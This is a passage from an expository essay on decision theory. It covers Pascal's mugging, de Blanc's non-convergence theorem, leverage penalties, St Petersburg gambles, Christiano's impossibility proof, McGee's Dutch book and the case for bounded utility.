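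Pascal values happy days in proportion to their number, and he values his wallet at one happy day. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger has these powers and will keep whatever promise he makes. So the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of the offer is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, 99 more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. When Pascal worries that he may be confused about infinite values, the mugger assures him that the mugger's powers are finite.

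The mugger succeeds because Pascal names a probability before the mugger names the prize. In an early reply, *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) noted that the mugger never objects to Pascal's remark that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less credible than a promise of 100. Pascal could likewise say that a promise of more happy days is less credible. If P(n) is the chance of receiving n days when the mugger promises n, Pascal should pay only if n × P(n) is more than 1. If P(n) is 1/(1,000n), for instance, no promise is large enough. Whether Pascal should pay therefore depends on how fast credibility should fall as promises grow.

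### Why the stakes outgrow the probabilities

On one popular theory of probability, credibility does not fall fast enough. The theory makes Occam's razor precise by measuring a hypothesis's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. This length is called its Kolmogorov complexity, K, and the hypothesis's probability before we look at any evidence is about 2⁻ᴷ. A 20-bit hypothesis starts with a probability of about one in a million, and each further bit halves it.

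This penalty is too small to offset the stakes, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Suppose the stranger's story takes 10,000 bits to describe with the number of victims left blank, which gives it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. If filling in 3^^^^3 takes another 100 bits, the probability falls to about 10⁻³⁰⁴⁰. The threat becomes about 10³⁰ times less likely, but the number of lives at stake grows by a vastly larger factor.

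Bostrom's numbers are too small to show this, as Yudkowsky complained in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A promise to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰) has little expected value if the story behind it takes many more than 332 bits to describe, because 2⁻³³² is already about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if the promise is to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would have to take more than a googol bits for its complexity to make the expected value small, and nobody thinks it is that complicated. Bostrom's mugger therefore needs Pascal to commit himself in advance, whereas Yudkowsky's can state his full threat first and still persuade someone who penalises only complexity.

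### Expected utilities that do not converge

The trouble does not require a mugger. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), the mathematician Peter de Blanc considered an agent who feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back each time. She has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. He made three assumptions:

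- She gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits her data.
- There is a computable function that gives, for each program, a positive number no greater than the probability of the environment it describes. Giving the nth program a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ would meet this condition.
- Her utility is unbounded, and its absolute value never falls below some unbounded computable function.

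The expected utility of trying k is the sum over all hypotheses f of p(f) × U(f(k)). De Blanc proved that this sum does not converge.

The proof uses a function B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for k. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For every program that outputs a number m, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits all the data and answers k with something whose utility is at least m in absolute value. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so B must infinitely often exceed 1 divided by that bound. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute a term of absolute value 1 or more to the expected utility, so the series cannot converge.

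The sum always converges if the utility function is bounded, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

This result is worse for the agent than advice to pay muggers, because every untested option, including keeping her money, has an undefined expected utility, so the rule gives her no advice. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the theorem to an agent who interacts with her environment over time, and listed some ways out. Perhaps she should not take every computable environment seriously. The proof also assumes that she cares only about her perceptions, such as the sight of her family, but perhaps her utility should depend on the world itself. An uncomputable utility function can also be unbounded and have finite expectations. He suggested that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function.

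### A penalty for large impacts

Another reply is that probabilities should shrink as fast as the stakes grow. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson first proposed this in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. If the fate of N people depends on the choices of a few, then only a few of those N people can have that much influence. Before looking at any evidence, I should therefore think my chance of being one of them is at most some small constant divided by N. Multiplying this chance by N lives leaves only the constant, so naming a bigger number no longer helps the mugger.

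Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he objects that it can make someone ignore overwhelming evidence. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives and, when his victim doubts him, tears open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself at a keyboard. Under the penalty, she should still be certain that he is lying. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, she would need more than a googol bits of evidence, but her eyes deliver only about a million bits a second, or 3 × 10¹⁵ in a century.

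The same reasoning would apply to ordinary science. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. The equations imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, and that we could prevent this by destroying ourselves. Her colleague rejects the equations, however well they fit, because they would give people alive today too much influence.

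Yudkowsky later noticed that the penalty does let evidence affect what people do. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the victim's probability rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N. The expected number of lives saved is then about a billion, so she hands over the five dollars while still practically certain that he is lying. She would do the same if he had promised far more lives on the same evidence. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind odd. He says that if he saw the sky tear himself, he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong.

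The penalty is harmless for numbers of the size we might expect in our own universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived could determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸, but about 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it, and a person can get that much by looking around the room.

The leverage penalty alone does not make expected utilities converge. If there is one chance in N of saving N lives, one in N + 1 of saving N + 1, and so on, each possibility adds one life to the expected total, which grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore tentatively favours combining the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. The contributions then shrink like 2⁻ᴷ and have a finite sum, even if utility is proportional to lives. De Blanc's theorem does not rule this out, because no computable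 function can stay below probabilities that shrink this way, so his second assumption fails.

Hanson's reasoning suits threats to other people better than promises of benefits to the person being mugged. Bostrom's Pascal would be one person with a very long life, not one of a few people who control the fate of many. We could extend the penalty to him by counting moments of life instead of people, since very few moments in such a life could determine its length, but counting this way is a further assumption.

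### Many muggers

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal first assigns the mugger's promise a probability that falls as the promised reward grows. The mugger's boss responds by adding more muggers, 2ˣ of them for a promise of x days, and the expected utility of paying no longer converges. Pascal can restore convergence by choosing a probability that falls even faster, but he has to admit that his only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet.

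A stranger then asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for turning the mugger down. This is absurdly unlikely, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story. Hiller and Hasan argue that for each far-fetched benefit of paying there is an equally far-fetched benefit of refusing, and that the two sets cancel. The mugger draws attention only to the benefits of paying. Pascal can therefore keep his wallet without giving up expected utility or ignoring small probabilities in general. He should still count the slight risk that a needless drive will worsen climate change, because driving is more likely to do harm than good.

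The mugger objects that he has at least given his word. Hiller and Hasan answer that someone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would hardly need the victim's wallet, so asking for it is evidence against the mugger's claim.

Yudkowsky had already rejected replies of this kind, because the probabilities would have to balance almost exactly. Even with Bostrom's modest numbers, the extra chance from paying is worth more than the wallet unless refusing is at least 99 percent as likely to bring the prize. If the mugger promises 10³⁰ days, the two chances must agree to within one part in 100 trillion. Evidence that he is a fraud might favor refusing, but Pascal's choice would still depend on a minute difference between two tiny probabilities.

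Hiller and Hasan can reply that Pascal has no grounds for favouring either side, though they concede that he should perhaps pay if he had some. But having no grounds to favour either of two chances is weaker than having grounds to think them equal to fourteen decimal places. Cancelling is also unreliable when there are infinitely many possibilities. If paying and refusing each have an infinite list of possible benefits, all with the same expected value, we can match the lists one for one and leave nothing over. But we can also match the first item on one list with the millionth on the other, the second with the next, and so on, which leaves 999,999 items over.

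### Mistakes about one's own estimates

A third way to resist the mugger is to doubt one's own calculations. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Russell has Pascal meet his friend Arnauld after the robbery. Arnauld points out that it is very hard to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁹, though the difference determines whether Bostrom's offer is a good one. Pascal should therefore decide now how to treat future muggers, allowing for the mistakes he is likely to make when he meets them.

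Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell which kind he is facing. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whatever Pascal estimates at the time. Each mugger asks Pascal for his estimate and promises enough days to make the offer worth 1.5 times the wallet according to that estimate.

| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Value by his estimate | Value by his plan |
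|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | About 7,500 |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest. He finds this bizarre, but it makes sense, because a very low estimate of the chance that a mugger will deliver is more likely to be too low, and the mugger has raised the prize to make up for it.

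Arnauld adds that errors in tiny probabilities tend to inflate expected utilities. If the true chance is 10⁻¹⁵ and someone is equally likely to estimate 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁶, the average estimate is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times too high. Correcting for such errors is useful for a donor who must choose between mosquito nets and a speculative project whose chance of success nobody can measure well. But any correction is finite, so if Pascal divides his estimates by 1,000, a mugger can promise more than 1,000 times as much. Russell's characters conclude that planning for mistakes helps with the practical problem but not with the theoretical one.

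### When the odds are given

All these replies are about what probability to assign to the mugger's promise. The reductio against unbounded utility instead uses a lottery with stipulated probabilities. Suppose a reliable machine will toss a fair coin 100 times and save N lives if it lands heads every time, which has a chance of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The alternative is to save 1,000 people for certain. An agent who values lives in proportion to their number prefers the machine if N is more than about 1.3 × 10³³. She has no testimony to doubt, and we can stipulate that refusing brings no secret reward. She might accept a leverage penalty and conclude that she will never meet such a machine, but that would not change how she ranks the two options.

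Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, uses two cases to separate the two problems. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the other, a warlord asks for pocket change and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and accept the warlord's offer, even if both offers have the same expected value. He thinks we may ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that could come true only if our best understanding of the world were badly wrong. Snow in Los Angeles and 100 heads in a row are unlikely but not outlandish, so someone who follows his principle can refuse every offer of magic and still gamble recklessly on events like these.

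Some muggings may not rely on claims of magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), the mugger appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and to the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect it. Hiller and Hasan answer that at least some of these chances are balanced by opposite ones. This balance has to be shown case by case, and it is less obvious here than for a mugger who claims to come from the Seventh Dimension.

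Defenders of unbounded utility can draw one argument from the difficulty of judging real offers. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that when people imagine a reckless choice, they may worry that someone is tricking them, or that their evidence or their minds are unreliable. These would be good reasons to refuse in real life, but the example is supposed to exclude them. If such worries produce most of our reluctance, that reluctance is weaker evidence that no prize could justify the gamble. However, the coin-tossing machine gives less reason for these worries than the mugger does, and many people would still save the 1,000.

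### From recklessness to infinity obsession

The mugger deliberately promised only a finite payoff, but a reckless agent cannot easily keep infinite payoffs out of her decisions. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory infinity-obsessed if it ranks any nonzero chance of an infinite payoff above any certain finite payoff. They prove that recklessness about finite payoffs makes a theory infinity-obsessed, just as negative recklessness leads to an obsession with avoiding eternal misery. The proof does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

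Consider three options. A gives eternal happiness with probability p and otherwise nothing. B gives y years of happiness in exactly the circumstances where A gives eternal happiness, and otherwise nothing. C gives x years of happiness for certain.

1. Because the agent is reckless, there is some finite y that makes B better than C.
2. Eternal happiness is better than y years of it. So whatever happens, A turns out at least as well as B, and A is therefore at least as good as B.
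3. By transitivity, A is better than C.

Since p can be as small as we like and x as large as we like, she prefers any chance of eternity to any finite life. Her preferences therefore violate continuity, which a reckless agent can satisfy if every prize is finite.

The second step relies on the dominance principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Beckstead and Thomas think it would be remarkable to reject this principle here. They also think our current knowledge of cosmology leaves some kinds of infinite payoff possible, so it is hard to say that such payoffs have no chance at all.

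The obsession gets worse if we make the slightly stronger assumption that an option is better overall when it is as good as another in some cases and better in the rest. Compare a 0.2 percent chance of eternal happiness, and nothing otherwise, with a 0.1 percent chance of it and a finite Utopia otherwise. We can arrange things so that the first option brings eternal happiness whenever the second does, which makes them equally good in those cases. In all the others, the first offers a small chance of eternal happiness, while the second offers a certain Utopia. An infinity-obsessed agent prefers the small chance, so she must prefer the first option overall, however good Utopia is.

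Such an agent might still behave much as we do. Perhaps the best way to reach an infinite payoff, if one is possible, is to help civilisation survive and flourish, which is also good for ordinary reasons. But her reasons would be strange. She would avoid smoking mainly to live until someone discovers how to live for ever, and would see avoiding lung cancer as a minor benefit.

Beckstead and Thomas also describe a future in which the two aims conflict. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, correctly, that no infinite payoff is possible. They can use their resources to build an extremely good finite utopia or to keep looking for an infinite payoff. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure will make them more confident that the search is hopeless, but they will continue unless they become completely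 certain, which may never happen.

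## Contradictions from gambles with infinitely many outcomes

A reckless agent's preferences are consistent as long as every lottery has finitely many outcomes, so people who find her choices foolish cannot accuse her of contradicting herself. But if a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes, unbounded utility conflicts with principles that seem at least as secure as the rule of maximising expected utility, even if each outcome has finite value. Defenders of that rule use some of these principles against their opponents.

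### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility. She therefore has a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility:

EU = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum exceeds every finite number, although the player has a 7/8 chance of winning 8 units or less.

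The original gamble paid money, and diminishing marginal utility seemed to solve the problem. If the prizes are 2ⁿ ducats and utility is the logarithm of the prize, the gamble is worth the same as 4 ducats for certain. But with large enough prizes, a gamble can have infinite expected utility under any unbounded utility function, an observation that Beckstead and Thomas trace to the mathematician Karl Menger, writing in 1934. For each n, we choose an outcome with a utility of at least 2ⁿ, which exists because utility has no ceiling, and give it a probability of 1/2ⁿ. If the utility of saving x lives is ln(1 + x), the first four prizes are 7, 54, 2,980 and 8,886,110 lives, and the tenth is a number with 445 digits. If utility has a ceiling, no choice of prizes can raise the expected utility above it.

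### A gamble better than all its own results

An infinite expected utility is hard to interpret. Mark Colyvan's "Petrograd" gamble pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble however the coin lands, so it should be better, yet both have infinite expected utility. One could reply that expected utility is only meant to rank gambles for which it is finite.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give an argument from Hájek and Nover that respects this limit. Suppose the game stops after n tosses and pays nothing if none of them lands heads. This shortened gamble has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of n. The full gamble never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it is better. Since n can be any number, the full gamble is better than every finite prize. Every prize it can pay is finite, so it is better than every result it could have.

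This violates prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that if lottery A is better than every possible outcome of lottery B, then A is better than B. If A and B are both the St Petersburg gamble, the principle implies that the gamble is better than itself. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with two tickets, A and B, for St Petersburg games played with different coins. If the holder of B learns that it has won 1,024 units, she will wish she could exchange her winnings for the unplayed ticket A, and the same would be true whatever B had won. Yet before either game is played she has no reason to prefer A, since the tickets are alike and the same reasoning would favour B.

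Russell and Isaacs conclude that no outcome is exactly as good as the ticket. The ticket is better than any finite prize, but it is worse than anything better than every finite prize, because it is sure to yield a finite one. Adding infinite numbers to the utility scale does not help, because an outcome guaranteed to have any proposed utility would still be either better or worse than the ticket.

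### Why Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded

Savage's 1954 theory derives probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. The agent can compare every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including the St Petersburg gamble if utility is unbounded. Savage's seventh axiom includes a weak form of prospect-outcome dominance: if A is at least as good as every possible outcome of B, then A is at least as good as B. Together with his other axioms, this rules out unbounded utility.

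1. Let A be the St Petersburg gamble. The argument from shortened games shows that A is better than every finite prize.
2. Let B be the same gamble, except that it pays 4 units instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads. B is better than A, because it pays more in that case and the same in all others.
3. Every outcome of B is finite, so A is better than each of them. By the seventh axiom, A is at least as good as B, which contradicts step 2.

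One way to avoid this result is to weaken the axioms. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes a set that some agents with unbounded utility can satisfy. Every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies these.

### The same problem without expected utility

Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting expected utility does not remove the conflict. They construct a generalised St Petersburg gamble from recklessness alone.

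1. Take any payoff x₀. By recklessness, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁, and otherwise nothing, is better than x₀ for certain.
2. In the same way, there is an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, an x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on.
3. Let A be the lottery that gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.
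4. For any n, compare A with a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ and nothing otherwise. We can arrange for both to pay xₙ in the same cases. In all other cases A pays something and the simpler gamble pays nothing, so A is at least as good.
5. By step 2, that simpler gamble is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. By transitivity, so is A.
6. Since n can be any whole number, A is better than every one of its own outcomes.

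For an agent with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², the payoffs only have to grow faster. If x₀ has a utility of 1, utilities of 5, 81 and 5,185 are enough for x₁, x₂ and x₃.

Step 4 relies on outcome-outcome dominance, the principle that Beckstead and Thomas also use to show that reckless agents are infinity-obsessed. A reckless theory that satisfies transitivity must therefore violate either this principle or prospect-outcome dominance. Beckstead and Thomas find both principles compelling, but outcome-outcome dominance more so. They consider the conflict a serious objection to recklessness because the timid theories they examine avoid it.

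A reckless agent will probably give up prospect-outcome dominance, which is harder to justify when the prospect B has infinitely many outcomes. If B has finitely many, one of them is the best. By outcome-outcome dominance, B is no better than getting that outcome for certain, so by transitivity, anything better than that outcome is better than B. If B has infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best one, and this derivation fails, though the principle may still be true.

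### Christiano's impossibility theorem

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, has given a shorter proof that does not assume transitivity, or even that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries. It shows that no preferences over lotteries with infinitely many outcomes can have all three of these properties:

- **Antisymmetry:** it is never the case that A is better than B and B is better than A.
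- **Unbounded Utilities:** there are an outcome X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, … such that an even chance of X₀ or X₁ is better than X₀, an even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than X₁, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ is better than X₂, and so on.
- **Dominance:** take two lists of lotteries, A₀, A₁, … and B₀, B₁, …, and probabilities p₀, p₁, … that sum to 1. If each B is better than the corresponding A, then the mixture that gives each Bᵢ with probability pᵢ is better than the one that gives each Aᵢ with probability pᵢ.

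The second property means that each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before, measured from X₀. For example, the utilities could be 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

The proof uses a lottery X∞ that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. We replace each outcome with a gamble that is better by the second property.

| Probability | Outcome in X∞ | Better replacement |
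|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ | Even chance of X₀ or X₁ |
| 1/4 | X₁ | Even chance of X₀ or X₂ |
| 1/8 | X₂ | Even chance of X₀ or X₄ |
| 1/16 | X₄ | Even chance of X₀ or X₈ |

By Dominance, the lottery made of these replacements is better than X∞. But this new lottery's chance of X₀ is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, its chance of X₁ is 1/4, its chance of X₂ is 1/8, and so on. These are the same chances as in X∞, so X∞ is better than itself, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

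The proof only regroups probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1, so regrouping them does not change their sum. It never adds up utilities, so it avoids the nonsense that can come from rearranging a series that does not converge.

The proof also does not depend on the doubling. Suppose someone thinks that a guaranteed life of any length is worse than a 99.9 percent chance of one ten times as long. We can then build X∞ with probabilities that fall by 0.1 percent at each step instead of by half, and the same replacements turn it into itself. So anyone who would always make a trade like the devil's has to give up Dominance or refuse to rank such lotteries.

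Giving up Dominance also has odd results. One way to give it up is to treat all lotteries with infinite expected utility as equally good or impossible to compare. The agent then doesn't consider such a lottery any better when every outcome pays a dollar more.

Christiano's stronger version uses a principle that is harder to give up. Weak Dominance compares a mixture only with a single outcome: if every lottery in the mixture is better than outcome X, the mixture is better than X, and if every one is worse, the mixture is worse. In exchange, the proof assumes that utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor, so that good and bad outcomes can alternate, each more than twice as far from the baseline as the last. An example is

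| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility** | 1 | −3 | 7 | −15 | 31 | … |

We can pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Within each pair, the first outcome is twice as likely as the second, so the first pair is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3, the second is worth 2/3 × 7 − 1/3 × 15 = −1/3, and every later pair is also worth −1/3. The lottery is a mixture of gambles that are all worse than the baseline, so it is worse than the baseline. But we can also leave the first outcome alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. The first outcome is worth 1 and every pair is now worth 1/3, so the lottery is also better than the baseline.

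An agent whose utility is bounded below but not above can satisfy Weak Dominance by ranking every lottery with infinite expected utility above every outcome. This does not work for an agent whose utility is unbounded in both directions, such as a utilitarian who thinks that happiness and misery can both grow without limit. Christiano suggests that people committed to such utilities should perhaps stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

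### McGee's Dutch book

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne present his bets using a fair coin that is tossed until it lands tails. The agent values each additional dollar equally.

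| Bet | She loses | She gains | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The list never ends, with each loss $2 more than twice the last and each gain $3 more than twice the last. Every bet has a positive expected value, so she accepts them all. But whenever tails first comes up, she loses $1 overall. If it first comes up on toss 3, for example, she gains $21 on the third bet and loses $22 on the fourth.

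With only the first ten bets, she has a 99.8 percent chance of losing $1 and one chance in 1,024 of gaining $3,069, for an expected gain of about $2. Each further bet roughly doubles the possible gain and halves its probability. If she takes infinitely many, she loses $1 with no chance of a gain. McGee's argument requires unbounded utility because the stakes could not keep doubling if utility had an upper limit.

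The obvious objection is that nobody ever makes infinitely many bets. McGee, quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, replies that we need not worry about such cases if we are interested in decision theory only for practical purposes. But he thinks it would still be surprising if we could be rational only because we make finitely many choices.

Arntzenius and colleagues object instead that being open to a Dutch book doesn't show that an agent is irrational if the book involves infinitely many bets. An agent who could commit herself in advance would take the first ten bets, or the first million, and stop. Without that ability, she may have good reason to accept each bet and still lose overall. In *Trust in Bayes* (2008), Yudkowsky adds that no finite number of bets is best, just as no integer is largest, because one more bet always raises the expected gain.

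He also argues that capping utility would not solve this kind of problem. Suppose an agent's utility cannot exceed that of $1. Someone offers her 50 cents today, or 75 cents if she waits until tomorrow, or 87.5 cents if she waits another day, and so on. If she always waits for the larger amount, she never gets anything.

In a comment on *Trust in Bayes*, Neel Krishnaswami replies that this misses McGee's point. Judging bets one at a time by their expected value makes sense only if the expected value of the whole set equals the sum of the individual expected values. In McGee's case the individual values sum to $2, while the whole set is worth −$1. Krishnaswami adds that the two figures are equal if utility is bounded. In this respect, McGee's case differs from the case of endless waiting, which involves no chance. But McGee's agent also faces an endless series of decisions, so it is hard to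 tell how much of the trouble comes from her utility function.

### A losing strategy with only two tickets

Russell and Isaacs describe a case that doesn't involve an endless series of bets. Lin values money in proportion to its amount and owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger in Long Beach offers her a similar ticket, B, plus $100 in exchange for it. The round trip costs $50, so she expects to come out ahead and sets off. When she arrives, she learns that B has just won $16. Her unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, or any other finite sum, so she keeps A and goes home, having wasted $50. She would have done the same whatever B had won.

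If Lin looks ahead, she will stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs have a second case for people who do this. In it, the stranger will visit Lin, tell her what A has won, and offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows that she will accept once she hears the result, whatever it is. Beforehand, she would rather lose $50 than make that exchange, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She could have met the stranger, kept A and paid nothing.

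Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose we divide the possibilities into a finite or infinite list of cases, each with a positive probability. Under this principle, if B is at least as good as A in every case and better in at least one, then B is better than A overall. Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence, covers only finite lists.

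Lin changes her mind in predictable ways and pays to avoid information. This is awkward for many defenders of expected utility, who criticise people who give Allais's answers for doing the same. Russell and Isaacs argue that the case against such behaviour does not depend on how many things a person might learn, and that questions with infinitely many possible answers are entirely normal. Lin could be excused on the ground that she is not to blame for what her future self will do, though Allais could have offered the same excuse.

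The countable principle rules out any endless series of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the last, but it does not strictly require bounded utility. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She always prefers the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle but violate continuity, and she would give up a certain trip to the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium. The principle therefore rules out recklessness about ever larger finite prizes but still allows some obsessions with small chances.

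Russell and Isaacs are not sure the principle is correct. They consider Methuselah, who says that for any probability above zero, there is some number of extra years of life that he would rather have with that probability than $1 for certain. These preferences seem fine to them, but allow a St Petersburg gamble and the problems that follow from it.

### Restricting the lotteries

Defenders of unbounded utility can avoid many of these problems by refusing to rank the lotteries that cause them. The simplest restriction is to rank only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. This excludes the St Petersburg gamble, Beckstead and Thomas's generalised version and Christiano's X∞.

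But ordinary uncertainty does not seem to fit a restriction to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Nobody can write down a finite list of all the populations that humanity might have. If physics allows only finitely many outcomes, then there is a best possible outcome and utility has a ceiling. Utility could still be unbounded if each decision had finitely many possible outcomes but the range of possible decisions were infinite. Christiano objects that his parents' decisions about how to raise him affected what he would do in every situation he might later face. If there are infinitely many such situations, those decisions had infinitely many possible outcomes.

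A less severe restriction allows infinitely many outcomes as long as the expected utility is finite. A lottery that gives 2ⁿ units of utility with probability 2/3ⁿ, for each positive integer n, has no largest prize, but its expected utility is only 4. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms for preferences over a set of lotteries that hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility and every lottery in the set has a finite expected utility. The set can include lotteries with infinitely many outcomes without forcing utility to be bounded. Savage's argument that utility must be bounded does not apply, because Fishburn does not assume that the agent can compare every conceivable lottery.

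This restriction is stable in some ways. If two lotteries have finite expected utilities, so does any mixture of them. An agent's finite expectations also stay finite when she learns something to which she had given a positive probability. But an infinite mixture can violate the restriction even when all its parts are certain outcomes, as the St Petersburg gamble does. The agent must then leave the game unranked, although she can rank every prize in it and knows the probability of each.

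The restriction limits her beliefs as well as her preferences. She must rule out the possibility that she is playing such a game, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning a St Petersburg gamble makes her expected utility infinite. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* offers an example of suitable beliefs, in which each planet has a utility of 1 and the probability that the universe contains exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. The expected number of planets is then only 2, and an agent with such beliefs would doubt that any casino could pay out a vast number of them. The author replies that such beliefs require a very strange bias against large numbers. De Blanc's theorem supports the reply, since on his assumptions the expected utilities of an agent with unbounded utility do not converge.

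Arntzenius and colleagues call such restrictions a "craven line of retreat" and would use them only as a last resort. The restrictions also fail to block McGee's Dutch book. Each of his bets has only three possible results, and the whole set guarantees a loss of $1, so the restrictions allow every lottery involved. The agent can avoid the loss only by refusing some of the bets or doubting that anyone could pay the larger prizes.

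Even if a restriction removed every contradiction, the original argument against unbounded utility would remain. The government deciding whether to accept a 99.999 percent chance of catastrophe faces only three possible outcomes, all finite, so a large enough prize still makes the gamble better. A St Petersburg gamble cut to 1,001 tosses produces no contradictions, because it has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of 1,001. But an agent who maximises expected utility would give up a certain 1,000 units for it, and she has only about one chance in 512 of winning more than that.

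## The costs of putting a bound on utility

Aumann and Dai used the reductio to argue that utility has an upper limit, an idea that is much older. In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote to Nicolaus Bernoulli about a St Petersburg game that pays 1 coin if heads first comes up on toss 1, 2 coins on toss 2, 4 on toss 3, and so on. Cramer supposed that no fortune is worth more to a sensible person than 2²⁴ coins, or about 17 million. Each of the first 24 prizes then adds half a coin to the game's expected value, and the later ones add one coin in total, so the game is worth 13 coins.

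Cramer admitted that his cap was not strictly accurate, since 100 million coins bring more satisfaction than 10 million. He also tried valuing money by its square root, which lowers the game's worth to just under 3 coins. But the square root has no upper limit, so if the prizes quadruple with each toss instead of doubling, the expected utility is infinite. With the cap, it stays finite whatever the prizes are.

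Kosonen notes that bounded utility is now the orthodox view in decision theory, because the standard axioms imply it once lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. Kosonen still finds the view troubling as a guide to ethics.

### How small a chance can be worth taking

Let the baseline have a utility of 0, and let B be the upper limit on utility. An agent can have x for certain, or a chance p of a prize g and otherwise the baseline. She prefers the gamble if p × u(g) is greater than u(x). Since u(g) cannot be more than B, this requires

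p > u(x) / B.

Some prize is good enough exactly when p is above this floor. If losing leaves her with an outcome b that is worse than the baseline, the floor rises to [u(x) − u(b)] / [B − u(b)]. That is why the government whose utility had a ceiling of 1 trillion refused every gamble with less than about a 0.8 percent chance of winning.

Suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 10¹⁰), so that B is 1.

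| Lives saved for certain | Utility | Chance a gamble must exceed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000001 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.091 | 9.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 0.9901 | 99.01% |

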